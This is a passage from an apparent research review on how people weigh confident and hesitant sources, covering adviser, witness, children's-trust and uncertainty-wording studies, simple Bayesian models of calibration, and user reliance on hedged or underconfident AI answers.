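Feedback doesn't always correct people's preference for confidence. In Price and Stone's experiments, students preferred the overconfident financial adviser even though they had learned how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues offer several reasons why feedback made so little difference. The students had no money at stake, so they may not have paid close attention. The advisers' confidence also differed by only 15 percentage points, which may have been too little for anyone to notice that one was overconfident.

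Another reason is that the overconfident adviser would look better to a student who checked one stock at a time. The two advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, and they were right about 18 of 24 stocks. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%. The overconfident adviser therefore came closer to the outcome on 18 stocks and the moderate one on only 6. All 18 of the moderate adviser's correct predictions were hesitant by comparison. The student would have had to look at all the predictions together to see that the moderate adviser's were better calibrated.

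Overconfident people can also keep their social status after others learn their actual ability. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) report three studies of this in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*. Group members who learned that someone had been overconfident didn't react negatively and still viewed the person positively. Status in a group is different from credibility on a particular question, so this doesn't contradict the witness experiments. But it suggests that a hesitant person can't count on confident rivals losing status when others learn the facts.

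In her doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, Tenney is more cautious about confidence. She concludes that the usual advice, to always be confident when others are evaluating you, is sound only if they believe your confidence is justified.

### Does the source know what it knows?

A listener who learns whether a source was right can also judge how well the source judges its own knowledge. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children’s and adults’ use of informant accuracy and calibration*, tested whether adults do this. They showed 296 people a machine that played music when someone put the right block on it. A cartoon character recommended one of two blocks and said either that she knew it was the better one or that she was guessing. Before seeing any evidence, 97% chose her block if she claimed to know and 79% if she said she was guessing.

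Some participants then saw her block fail six times out of six while the other block worked every time. Later she returned with two new blocks and said she knew which one worked. Participants were less likely to believe her if she had also claimed to know the first time. Their odds of choosing her block were about a third of those for participants who had heard her admit to guessing. When the first test was less clear-cut, with her block working two times out of six and the other two times out of three, there was no clear difference between the two groups. As with the identical twin, people made allowances for a confident mistake when it was understandable.

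Gelpí and colleagues also built a mathematical model of this reasoning, and a simplified version of it shows what a listener should make of a guess that turns out to be right. Suppose that people with self-knowledge say "I know" when they know the answer and "I'm guessing" when they don't. People without self-knowledge say one or the other at random. Anyone who knows the answer gets it right, and anyone who doesn't has a 50% chance. If *k* is the share of people who know the answer, the chance that someone says "I'm guessing" and is right is

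- (1 − *k*)/2 for a person with self-knowledge, who must really be guessing;
- (1 + *k*)/4 for a person without it, who may know the answer after all.

Dividing the first by the second gives 2(1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*), the factor by which the listener should multiply the odds that the person has self-knowledge. The factor is 1 when a third of people know the answer, so a hesitant correct answer should raise the odds on harder questions and lower them on easier ones. If a listener starts at 50%, the probability of self-knowledge should fall to 18% when 80% of people know the answer and rise to 62% when only 10% do.

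The right reaction to a source that is correct but unsure depends on what the source is unsure about. Doubt about something nearly everyone knows is a bad sign, but anyone might be unsure about the identity of a stranger in a passing car, which may partly explain why participants were so lenient with the hesitant witness. People do seem to take this difference into account. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite work by Kominsky and colleagues, who found that people tend to believe a confident speaker about things a person could know and a cautious speaker about things nobody could know.

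Young children find this harder. According to Gelpí and colleagues, the same research shows that five- and six-year-olds defer to someone who sounds sure even about unknowable facts, such as the number of leaves on all the trees in the world. In a 2011 paper by Tenney and colleagues, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy to judge people. But only the adults lowered their opinion of someone whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

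Other results for children are mixed. The four-year-olds tested by Gelpí and colleagues considered whether someone had been right before, but not whether the person's confidence had been appropriate. The three-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking accuracy. But Gelpí and colleagues also cite a study in which children as young as four did consider whether confidence had been appropriate, and another in which four-year-olds accepted information from someone who had admitted ignorance but not from someone who had been confidently wrong.

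As children get older, they increasingly side with a hesitant person who has been right before over a confident person who disagrees. They can do this just by remembering who was right, without understanding calibration.

In the 2011 experiments, adults became worse at using calibration, the more demanding skill, when they had to do a second task at the same time. The participants who judged Pozzi and Mazzarella's witnesses had no second task, and they received each new fact separately, with a chance to change their minds each time. Someone who hears a hedged answer in the middle of other work, and learns days later that it was right, may not connect the two.

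## Why is a confident error punished more than a hesitant correct answer?

People in the witness and adviser experiments marked a source down heavily for being sure and wrong, but hardly at all for being unsure and right. Psychologists offer two main explanations. One is that a confident speaker, unlike a hesitant one, makes a kind of promise. The other is that listeners use each answer to judge how well the source knows the limits of its own knowledge, and they learn much more about this from a confident error than from a hesitant correct answer.

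### Confidence as a promise

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), start from the problem that speakers can abuse communication, so listeners need a reason to believe what they hear. Speakers can provide one by committing to a message, which means accepting a cost if it turns out to be unreliable. The cost may be direct or may be a loss of reputation. On this account, sounding confident is a way to signal commitment, which leads to three predictions:

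1. People are more likely to accept a message if the speaker sounds confident.
2. If people accept a message because the speaker sounded confident, and it turns out to be unreliable, the speaker pays a cost.
3. The cost is smaller if people accepted the message for some other reason.

Earlier research had already established the first prediction. The evidence for the second was supportive but ambiguous, and nobody had tested the third.

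In the first three experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one not. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but trusted the hesitant one more after learning that the advice was bad. Both advisers had made the same mistake, so the mistake alone can't explain the switch.

The third and fourth experiments tested the third prediction. Participants chose between two advisers who differed in either confidence or competence, and they followed the more confident or more competent one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they lost more trust in the confident adviser than in the competent one.

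That result is the most distinctive evidence for the commitment account, but it has a simpler explanation. A confident manner is probably weaker evidence of competence than a good record, so a mistake outweighs it more easily. People could therefore lose more trust in an adviser they believed because of confidence than in one they believed because of a good record, without feeling that either had broken a promise.

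*The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021) compares commitment to the amount a speaker would bet on a claim. The comparison helps explain why the penalty for a confident error has to be large. Suppose that a speaker who sounds sure instead of hedging gains *g* in reputation if the answer is right and loses *c* if it is wrong. As with the advisers' ratings, sounding sure improves the speaker's reputation on average only if the chance of being right is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). If the gain and the loss are equal, speakers benefit from sounding sure about anything more likely than not. For "I'm sure" to indicate at least a 90% chance of being right, the loss has to be nine times the gain. In the adviser experiments it was only about 2.3 times the gain, which is why the break-even point was near 70%.

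Pozzi and Mazzarella explain that their hesitant witness's ratings barely changed because a hesitant speaker risks very little. They add that people often see understatement as more sincere or cooperative than overstatement. Speakers who hedge miss out on the reward for being right, so those with good evidence have a reason to sound sure. Pozzi and Mazzarella think this may be why underconfidence is rarer than overconfidence.

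However, the advice in the experiments by Vullioud and colleagues was always bad, so they didn't test hesitant advisers who were right. The commitment account's prediction about those advisers is an extrapolation.

### Confidence as a forecast

The calibration account began with the 2007 witness experiments. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* interprets the confident witness's loss of credibility as the result of what people inferred about the witness's calibration. But as that research defines calibration, a hesitant correct answer matches confidence to accuracy as poorly as a confident error does, so the definition can't explain why people react much more strongly to the error.

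The difference could come from how much a listener learns in each case. Two small models with made-up numbers illustrate how this might work. In each, the listener starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the source is the better kind, hears one answer, finds out whether it was right and updates by Bayes' rule.

The question in **Model A** is whether the source is an expert. Experts are right 90% of the time and hedge 20% of their answers, while novices are right 60% of the time and hedge 60% of their answers. Within each type, hedging and accuracy are independent, so an expert's hedged answers are right as often as their confident ones.

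| Answer | How often an expert gives it | How often a novice gives it | Chance that the source is an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and right | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 75% |
| Hesitant and right | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 33% |
| Confident and wrong | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 33% |
| Hesitant and wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 8% |

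Model A accounts for the confidence heuristic. Before the listener knows who is right, a confident answer raises the chance that the source is an expert to 67%, and a hedged one lowers it to 25%. But once the outcome is known, the model rates a hesitant correct answer as badly as a confident error, and a hesitant error worst. In the experiments, however, participants gave the lowest ratings to sources that were confident and wrong.

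Changing the numbers in Model A wouldn't stop it from wrongly ranking a hesitant error below a confident one. As long as novices hedge more and make more mistakes, hedging and mistakes both count against the source, and a hesitant error involves both. The listener in the model never considers that a hedge might be a useful warning about that particular answer.

In **Model B**, the listener doesn't know whether the source is calibrated. A calibrated source is right 95% of the time when it sounds sure and 60% of the time when it sounds unsure. An uncalibrated source is right 75% of the time either way. Both hedge equally often, so a hedge alone doesn't make either kind of source more likely.

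| Answer | Chance of this outcome if calibrated | Chance of this outcome if uncalibrated | Chance that the source is calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Hesitant and right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 44% |
| Confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Hesitant and wrong | 0.40 | 0.25 | 62% |

Now the source loses 6 percentage points for the hesitant correct answer and 33 for the confident error. The model thus produces the pattern seen in the experiments without any promises or penalties. One confident error is strong evidence of poor calibration because a calibrated source is almost never wrong when it says it is sure, whereas one hesitant correct answer is only weak evidence.

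### Where Model B fails

Model B gives its highest score to the hesitant error, above even the confident correct answer. But in the adviser experiments, listeners rated hesitant advisers who were wrong every time much lower than correct advisers, whether confident or hesitant. People want a source to know the answer as well as its own limits. Model B doesn't account for how much the source knows, so a source that is often wrong but always gives a warning gets a high score.

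Model B also can't explain why hesitancy lowers a source's credibility before the outcome is known, which Model A explains easily. This suggests that listeners judge both qualities. As a crude check, averaging the two models' percentages gives 65% for the confident correct answer, 39% for the hesitant correct answer, 35% for the hesitant error and 25% for the confident error. An average of two different probabilities doesn't mean much in itself, but it puts the four cases in the same order as the ratings in both adviser experiments.

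Gelpí and colleagues tested the idea more rigorously with their music-machine experiment. They compared a full model, which infers both how much people know in general and whether they have self-knowledge, with versions that lacked one or both inferences. Even after a penalty for its extra complexity, the full model beat the best reduced version by odds of more than two million to one. The versions without the self-knowledge inference could fit participants' choices only by assuming that people misstate their confidence more than a quarter of the time, compared with 1% in the full model. However, the character in this experiment always recommended the worse block, so the comparison shows how people learn from confident and hesitant errors but doesn't test hesitant correct answers.

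The best-fitting version of the full model also assumed that 80% of people have self-knowledge. If the listener in Model B starts at 80% instead of 50%, a hesitant correct answer lowers the figure to 76% and a confident error lowers it to 44%, so the difference between the two doesn't depend on starting at 50%.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Most results fit both accounts. In the first adviser experiment, people rated accurate but hesitant advisers lower than accurate, confident ones, and Sah and colleagues suggested that the hesitant advisers had been punished somewhat for poor calibration. But the commitment account predicts the same gap, since the confident advisers had committed more strongly and been right. To separate the two accounts, researchers have to check whether the hesitant source's own rating falls once people learn it was right.

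In the witness experiment, the hesitant witness who was right gained 0.07 points. He would have lost nearly 0.3 if the ratings had moved in proportion to Model B's percentages. This favours the commitment account, although being right may also have made him seem more knowledgeable, which could have hidden a small loss. The hesitant witness who was wrong also gained, which favours Model B. It predicts that rise, while the commitment account doesn't explain why someone who promised little would gain by being wrong. But participants may simply have preferred him to the confident witness beside him.

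Stronger hedges would better test Model B against the commitment account. Suppose a calibrated source is right only 30% of the time when it says it is very unsure. In Model B, a correct answer with this hedge lowers the chance that the source is calibrated to 29%, compared with 44% for the milder hedge. Under the commitment account, a stronger hedge means a smaller bet, so the penalty shouldn't grow.

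Another test would be to let participants learn how confident a speaker was from something never shared with anyone, such as a private notebook. A note that reads "I'm certain it was the red car" is as informative about calibration as the same words in court, but the writer has made no promise to a listener. If the car was blue, the calibration account predicts a similar loss of credibility in both cases, while the commitment account predicts a much smaller loss for the notebook.

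What a confident speaker is promising also matters. Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants at least partly forgave a confident witness who was misled by an identical twin, and at least partly marked down one who was right by luck. They shouldn't have done either if the promise is to be right. To explain this, Pozzi and Mazzarella cite the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who argued that trustworthy people keep their commitments and avoid making ones they can't keep. They also cite experiments by Markus Kneer in which people thought it acceptable to assert something false if the speaker had good evidence for it, but not to assert something without good evidence.

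If "I'm sure" is a promise to have good evidence, the two accounts are hard to distinguish, because someone who keeps that promise also has confidence that matches the evidence. Physical reactions can be ambiguous too. *The Effect of Hearsay on Speaker Commitment* measured activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, and acknowledges that a stronger response could mean indignation or just confusion. The 2011 experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* don't settle the matter either. Adults became worse at using calibration when they had a second task, but holding someone to a promise also requires remembering how sure they were and what happened.

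The calibration account seems the simpler explanation of credibility ratings, provided that listeners also judge how much a speaker knows. The commitment account is more useful when people want to punish a speaker as well as predict the next answer. For instance, if people marked down a confident speaker they would never hear from again, they would have no use for predicting that speaker's accuracy, but the penalty could still discourage others from exaggerating.

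### Right but unsure, many times over

The two accounts differ more clearly for a source that keeps giving hesitant correct answers. In Model B, each answer multiplies the odds that the source is calibrated by 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. The probability that it is calibrated falls from 50% to 25% after five answers and to 10% after ten. The commitment account predicts no such decline, because the source never breaks a commitment. The source may still end up less credible than a confident one that keeps being right.

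When hesitant advisers were right five times in a row, feedback raised their credibility by more than a point. Neither account alone predicts this. The advisers claimed only about 30% confidence, so under Model B the chance that they were calibrated would be about 1% after five correct answers. The commitment account can explain why they weren't punished, but not why they gained so much, unless listeners also judge how much an adviser knows.

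Model A includes knowledge, but it also gets this case wrong if the listener counts every hedge as new evidence of ignorance. After five hesitant correct answers, the chance that the source is an expert would then be 3%. If the listener treats the hedging as one habit and counts it once, the chance is 72%, compared with 94% for a source that was sure and right five times. This second result is much closer to how people rated the advisers.

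Model B needs a further change because it leaves out sources that know a great deal but don't realise it. Suppose one source in ten is underconfident and is right 95% of the time however unsure it sounds, and the rest are split equally between the two original kinds. After ten hesitant correct answers, the chance that the source is underconfident rises from 10% to 68%, and the chance that its next hesitant answer is right rises from 70% to 88%.

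A sensible listener would therefore lose faith in the source's hedges while relying more on its answers.

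## Does it matter how the doubt is worded, and who voices it?

In experiments, people think less of advisers who say they aren't sure, but usually not of advisers who give odds. An adviser predicting a baseball game might say "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" or "There's a 57% chance that the Cubs will win". The first answer expresses doubt about the adviser's own judgment, while the second describes how uncertain the game is.

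### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons report 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. They got advice on each game, supposedly from a different person. The advice was always good because it came from well-calibrated betting markets.

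Gaertig and Simmons varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed (*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, Chicago Booth Review, 2020).

| Wording | Rating compared with a flat "The Cubs will win" |
| --- | --- |
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |
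| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | The same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "I am very confident that the Cubs will win" | Higher |

When the question was how many points two teams would score, participants rated a range such as 197 to 217 no lower than a single figure.

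The penalty for "I am not sure" was large. By contrast, according to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the results at length, participants followed uncertain advice as readily as certain advice. In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one gave a definite prediction and the other an approximate chance, about 83% preferred the one who gave the chance, regardless of which adviser came first.

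The preference for odds makes sense. A team with a 57% chance loses 43% of the time, so an adviser who says it "will win" claims too much. If a flat prediction counts as 100%, its average penalty under Brier's rule is 0.43, compared with about 0.25 for saying 57%.

But people don't like uncertainty for its own sake. In a laboratory study, the advantage of odds over a flat prediction grew as the stated probability rose. INSEAD Knowledge reports that participants preferred figures such as 73% or 85% to those close to 50%. Gaertig and Simmons attribute this to the higher figures being more informative.

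The penalty for "probably" is harder to explain. The word is vague, but so is "more likely", which participants didn't mind. Perhaps "probably" sounds like an attempt to hide a gap in knowledge, while "more likely" sounds like the result of comparing two teams. However, "I am 57% confident" openly describes the speaker's own uncertainty, and it did no worse than a flat prediction. Giving a number may show that an adviser has thought about how sure to be.

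Nobody can know the result of a game in advance, so listeners may see odds as a sign of good judgment. But if a speaker says there is "a 60% chance" that the Capulets' enemies are the Montagues, the odds only reflect what the speaker doesn't know, because the answer is in *Romeo and Juliet*. Listeners might be less forgiving of that, although Woo found that people paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the type of uncertainty.

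### Ranges around a best guess

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) used 12 studies with 17,615 participants to test whether people use uncertain advice. Participants made a prediction and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only the best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the answer, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned money if it was accurate.

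In 11 of the 12 studies, people used the advice slightly more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the sports studies, the gain was about three percentage points. In the largest of these, with 3,842 people, participants chose the model's prediction 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without one.

This gain is small compared with the amount of good advice that people ignored, however it was worded. Whenever Gaertig and Simmons designed the advice to be good, it was closer to the truth on average than participants' own predictions. Yet in most studies people kept their own predictions well over half of the time. In one basketball study, 10.4% of participants adopted the model's predictions when they came without intervals, and 17.5% did when they came with intervals.

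Intervals also made bad advice more persuasive. In a study where the adviser's guesses were random, intervals raised the use of advice from 31.1% to 35.4%. Another study compared good and random advice and found that intervals had about the same effect on both. People followed the good advice more often, but the intervals didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

Part of the effect seems to come from people using an interval to judge their own guesses. In July 2020, participants predicted how many COVID-19 deaths the United States would have reported by 1 August. One model's best guess was 146,000, with a 95% chance that the total would be between 140,000 and 158,000. With the interval, someone who had guessed 180,000 could see that their figure was implausible, and someone who had guessed 150,000 could see that theirs was reasonable. Without it, both would know only that their guess differed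 from the model's.

The next table shows how this affected people whose first guess was inside or outside the interval. It also includes a study in which participants estimated how 100 people had answered an earlier survey. People with guesses outside the interval used the advice more when they saw the interval, while those with guesses inside it used the advice less. (The drop in the survey study could be chance.)

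| | Best guess only | Best guess and 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **COVID-19 deaths: average weight of advice** | | |
| First guess inside the interval | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| First guess outside the interval | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| **Survey answers: share who chose the adviser's estimate** | | |
| First guess inside the interval | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| First guess outside the interval | 36.3% | 46.3% |

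The pattern wasn't as clear in sport, where intervals sometimes also increased the use of advice among people whose guesses were inside them.

The actual number of deaths was 152,870. The model's best guess was nearly 7,000 too low, but its interval contained the answer. Ranges have an advantage over phrases like "I'm not sure" because they can be right even when the best guess is wrong. But even a well-calibrated 75% interval misses a quarter of the time, and Gaertig and Simmons note that seeing those misses could reduce trust.

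Of the 12 studies, the survey study comes closest to testing advice on a question of fact, because the answers already existed. Intervals increased the use of advice by about six percentage points, one of the largest effects among the studies. Participants also thought the adviser's estimates were more accurate when they came with an interval. So people accept stated uncertainty about existing facts as well as future events, although nobody would expect an adviser to know exactly how many of 100 strangers prefer politics to sport.

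A 75% interval and a wider 95% interval worked equally well. Both described the same amount of uncertainty, because a range has to be wider to have a higher chance of containing the answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to how uncertain an adviser is.

### Public facts and weak evidence

Government statistics and scientific findings are uncertain too, and officials may worry that admitting this will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with figures on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and climate change. Gaertig and Simmons report that van der Bles's team found no evidence that people trusted a scientific source less when it gave a numerical range. The team did find small losses of trust, mostly from verbal statements of uncertainty.

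A numerical range shows people how far off a figure could be. If a source says only that the figure is uncertain, people may imagine a larger error than the source has in mind. They may also take the statement as a comment on the quality of the research.

In three studies with 6,489 people in the UK, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues tested how doubts about the quality of evidence affect trust and decisions (*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, 2022). In the first, all participants read that about 8 in 100 people in the UK who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. One group also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed, and another that it was uncertain because there was too little data. Both groups trusted the figure less than people who read nothing about the quality of the evidence, and were less inclined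 to base decisions on it.

The effects were small, accounting for about 1.5% of the variation in trust and 0.8% of the variation in intended use. Later studies found that telling people that the evidence was good didn't significantly raise their trust. When the quality was unknown, people reacted much as they did when it was low. Giving a reason made no difference.

The loss of trust found in the first study was arguably justified. The study took place in April 2020, when limited testing made infections hard to count, so the people who read the warning had a more accurate idea of how reliable the figure was.

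### Experts who admit doubt

The effect of a hedge may also depend on who uses it. In 2010, Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala reported three experiments on consumers in which non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, and experts were more persuasive when they sounded uncertain. Tormala told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) that experts had gained "interest and influence by expressing minor doubts about their own opinion".

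Their explanation is that people expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be unsure. When a source breaks this expectation, people become curious and pay more attention to the message. But close attention only helps a source with good arguments, so an expert who admits doubt still has to give strong reasons.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which high-status experts had more influence when they spoke powerfully, and with Woo's finding that unsure experts often made people less confident. One difference may be that people often skim product reviews, so a surprising tone can make them read more carefully, while someone who has asked an expert for help is already paying attention.

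The result is also about small doubts in matters of opinion, so it doesn't show that an expert can say "I'm not sure" about a fact in their own field without losing credibility. Product reviews also can't show what happens when an unsure expert proves to be right, because a review is mostly opinion.

### Listeners who already have a view

Admitting uncertainty can also raise trust among some listeners and lower it among others. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 600 and 1,001 participants (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025).

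In the first experiment, people in the United States rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read either that mRNA vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis, or that they were not. Some also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the information and its source.

Admitting uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence fitted what people already believed and raised it when the evidence went against their beliefs. This was true of people who thought vaccines were safe and of people who didn't. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, which was about changes in extreme weather.

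Dries and colleagues had predicted this result. They reasoned that uncertainty makes welcome evidence seem less supportive of people's beliefs and unwelcome evidence seem less contradictory. People trust information more when it seems closer to what they believe. INSEAD Knowledge describes a similar case in recruitment, where a manager who has already settled on a candidate may prefer to hear that the person is "definitely" rather than "probably" the best.

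If so, people who already hold the right view should trust a hesitant correct answer less, and people who hold the wrong view should trust it more. But people who trust a correction more don't necessarily change their minds. A hedged correction may seem trustworthy partly because it leaves room for the reader to have been right. In these experiments, the effect of uncertainty on trust appeared to be independent of its effect on what people later believed, and there was no sign that uncertainty pushed people with opposing views further apart.

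These opposite reactions could also explain why some studies find that admitting uncertainty has no effect on trust. If half an audience gains 0.3 points of trust and the other half loses 0.3, the average doesn't change. However, earlier experiments on immigration, climate change and unemployment found that people's prior beliefs didn't affect how they reacted to uncertainty. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in those experiments weren't controversial enough, since people's beliefs had little effect on how much they trusted the figures in the first place.

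### Doubt in words and doubt in manner

Nearly all of these results show how people react to a source before they know whether it is right. In the 2018 sports studies, participants judged the advice before the games took place. In the experiments on public facts, weak evidence, vaccines and extreme weather, participants gave their ratings without first being shown whether the source was right.

In nine of the 12 interval studies, some or all participants saw how the adviser had done on earlier games. Three of these compared people who saw this record with people who didn't, and intervals had about the same effect in both groups. But participants never learned how their own choices turned out. So before the outcome is known, giving odds or a range can spare a source the lower rating that hesitancy usually brings. These studies don't show whether an adviser who said "57%" gets less credit for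 a correct prediction than one who said "will win".

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, did reveal how well people had done. Participants chose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions in photographs of faces. Both candidates had already done a practice round, and some participants read a statement from each. One candidate said he was confident he had done excellently, and the other said he had probably scored below average.

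Other participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. One stretched his arms across the chairs beside him and spoke firmly. The other leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. All participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. In a later experiment, participants met the candidates in person, and both candidates had average scores. The table shows how much participants wanted to work with each candidate, on a scale from 1 to 6.

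| | Confident in words | Cautious in words | Confident in manner | Cautious in manner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both scored below average** | | | | |
| Before participants knew | 4.39 | 3.19 | 4.12 | 3.07 |
| After they knew | 2.80 | 3.19 | 2.82 | 2.45 |
| **Both scored average** | | | | |
| Before participants knew | 4.39 | 3.81 | 4.74 | 3.95 |
| After they knew | 3.50 | 4.13 | 4.33 | 3.95 |

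At first, participants preferred the confident candidate whether he showed his confidence in words or in manner. After learning that both candidates had done badly, 60% of those who read the statements chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who watched the videos still chose the confident one. A version with female candidates gave similar results.

This may explain why the overconfident group members studied by Kennedy and colleagues kept their status, while overconfident witnesses lost credibility. The witnesses said how sure they were, but the group members showed confidence mostly through tone of voice and posture.

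Tenney and colleagues argue that confidence shown through manner is easier to disown than confidence put into words. A loud voice doesn't show whether the speaker is 70% or 95% sure, or what they are sure about. It is also harder to describe to someone else than a statement is to repeat. In another experiment, both candidates did badly and then denied ever having been confident. Participants found the denial more believable from the candidate who had shown his confidence only in his manner (3.63 out of 6) than from the one who had put it into words (2.33).

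But a confident manner doesn't always protect a candidate who turns out to have done badly. In a further experiment, everyone watched the same videos of two candidates tapping answers on a tablet, one nodding and the other hesitating. Some participants thought the candidates were doing the emotion task, while others thought they were rating products. Both candidates turned out to have done badly on the emotion task. Among participants who thought they had watched that task, 53% chose the cautious candidate, whereas 63% of those who thought they had watched product ratings chose the confident one.

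This fits the commitment account, because people can only hold speakers to a claim if they know what the claim was. The last experiment, about business advisers, also gives it some support. Participants who watched silent videos still thought the confident adviser was surer of his decisions than the cautious one, but after learning that each had got one of two decisions wrong, they rated the two about equally. When the confident adviser had also put his confidence in writing, participants rated him below the cautious one. However, participants who watched without sound also thought the confident adviser was a little less sure than participants who heard him did, so the calibration account could explain part of the difference.

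Tenney and colleagues mainly studied overconfidence, but their figures also show how people judged a cautious candidate. When both candidates did badly, the confident one lost a lot whether he had shown his confidence in words (1.59 points) or manner (1.30). The difference was bigger for the cautious candidate, who lost nothing if he had said that he had probably done badly, but 0.62 points if he had only looked unsure. Stated doubt protected him because it had told participants what to expect. A timid manner made him less attractive as a partner from the start and did not protect him later.

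The experiment with average scores is the closest test of what happens when someone does better than they said they would. The candidate who had said he was probably below average turned out to be average. His rating rose from 3.81 to 4.13, and 63% of participants chose him over the confident candidate. The margin of error is roughly 0.2 points, as it was for the hesitant witness, so the rise probably isn't due to chance.

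One candidate gained from doing better than he had said he would, while another, who had only looked timid, got the same score and gained nothing. The first may have benefited from the comparison with a rival who had claimed too much, and an average score on a practice round isn't the same as a correct answer to a question.

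## Do people ignore an AI's correct answers when it sounds unsure?

People accept fewer of an AI's correct answers when it sounds unsure. They often accept fewer of its wrong answers too, so lower reliance can do harm or good. To tell which, a study has to measure discrimination, which is how much more often people accept right answers than wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If hedging lowers both figures by 10 points, people rely on the AI less, but the gap is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

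The value of a hedge also depends on how often the AI is right. Let *q* be the share of its answers that are right, and suppose that hedging lowers acceptance of right answers by *r* points and of wrong ones by *w* points. If accepting a right answer is worth as much as turning down a wrong one, hedging helps only when

(1 − *q*) × *w* > *q* × *r*

*w* only has to be larger than *r* when the AI is right half the time, but it has to be more than nine times as large when the AI is right 90% of the time. Experimenters have mostly tested AIs that were right between 36% and 70% of the time, so their results may make hedging look more useful than it would be with an AI that is rarely wrong.

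### Doubt that makes people check

In a medical experiment with 404 participants, Kim and colleagues randomly chose which AI answers carried a hedge. One of the four groups saw no AI answers, and another saw answers without hedges. A third saw hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but"), and the fourth saw hedges from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but").

First-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the AI's answers and made them agree with it less often, but participants got more questions right. General hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues took the comparison from marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than general ones such as "It feels like". First-person wording seems to make a mild endorsement more persuasive and an admission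 of doubt more discouraging.

Participants also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their overall agreement with the AI fell by 6.1 points, but their accuracy rose. Half of the AI's answers were right and every question had a yes-or-no answer, so accuracy would have stayed the same if agreement with right and wrong answers had fallen equally. Agreement with wrong answers must therefore have fallen by more than 6.1 points, and agreement with right answers by less. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attribute the improvement to less reliance on wrong answers, although hedging didn't eliminate that reliance.

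The hedges were placed at random, so participants couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. They probably found out by checking, since they reported searching the internet more often when an answer had a first-person hedge. Someone who looks up a hedged answer that is correct loses time but can still get the question right.

But even a small drop in agreement with right answers matters when an AI is usually right. Suppose the hedges lowered agreement with right answers by 3 points and with wrong answers by 9, which would roughly fit the overall drop. People's accuracy would rise by 3 points if the AI were right half the time, but fall by about 2 points if it were right 90% of the time.

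### A ten-point drop in stated confidence

In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photograph, they chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. Each participant worked with one of three AIs, all of which were right 70% of the time. The AIs differed only in their average stated confidence, which was 60%, 70% or 80%, with individual scores up to 15 points higher or lower. Participants judged ten practice photographs, completed a questionnaire about trust and then judged 30 more photographs, without ever learning which answers were right.

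Participants adopted more of the calibrated AI's advice than the underconfident AI's (57.0% against 40.5%), and their accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI but only 6.5 points with the underconfident one. People working alone on these photographs were right about 65% of the time, so the gains imply a final accuracy of roughly 77% and 72%. Participants with the calibrated AI did clearly better than either they or the AI would have alone, while those with the underconfident AI did barely better than if they had copied its every answer.

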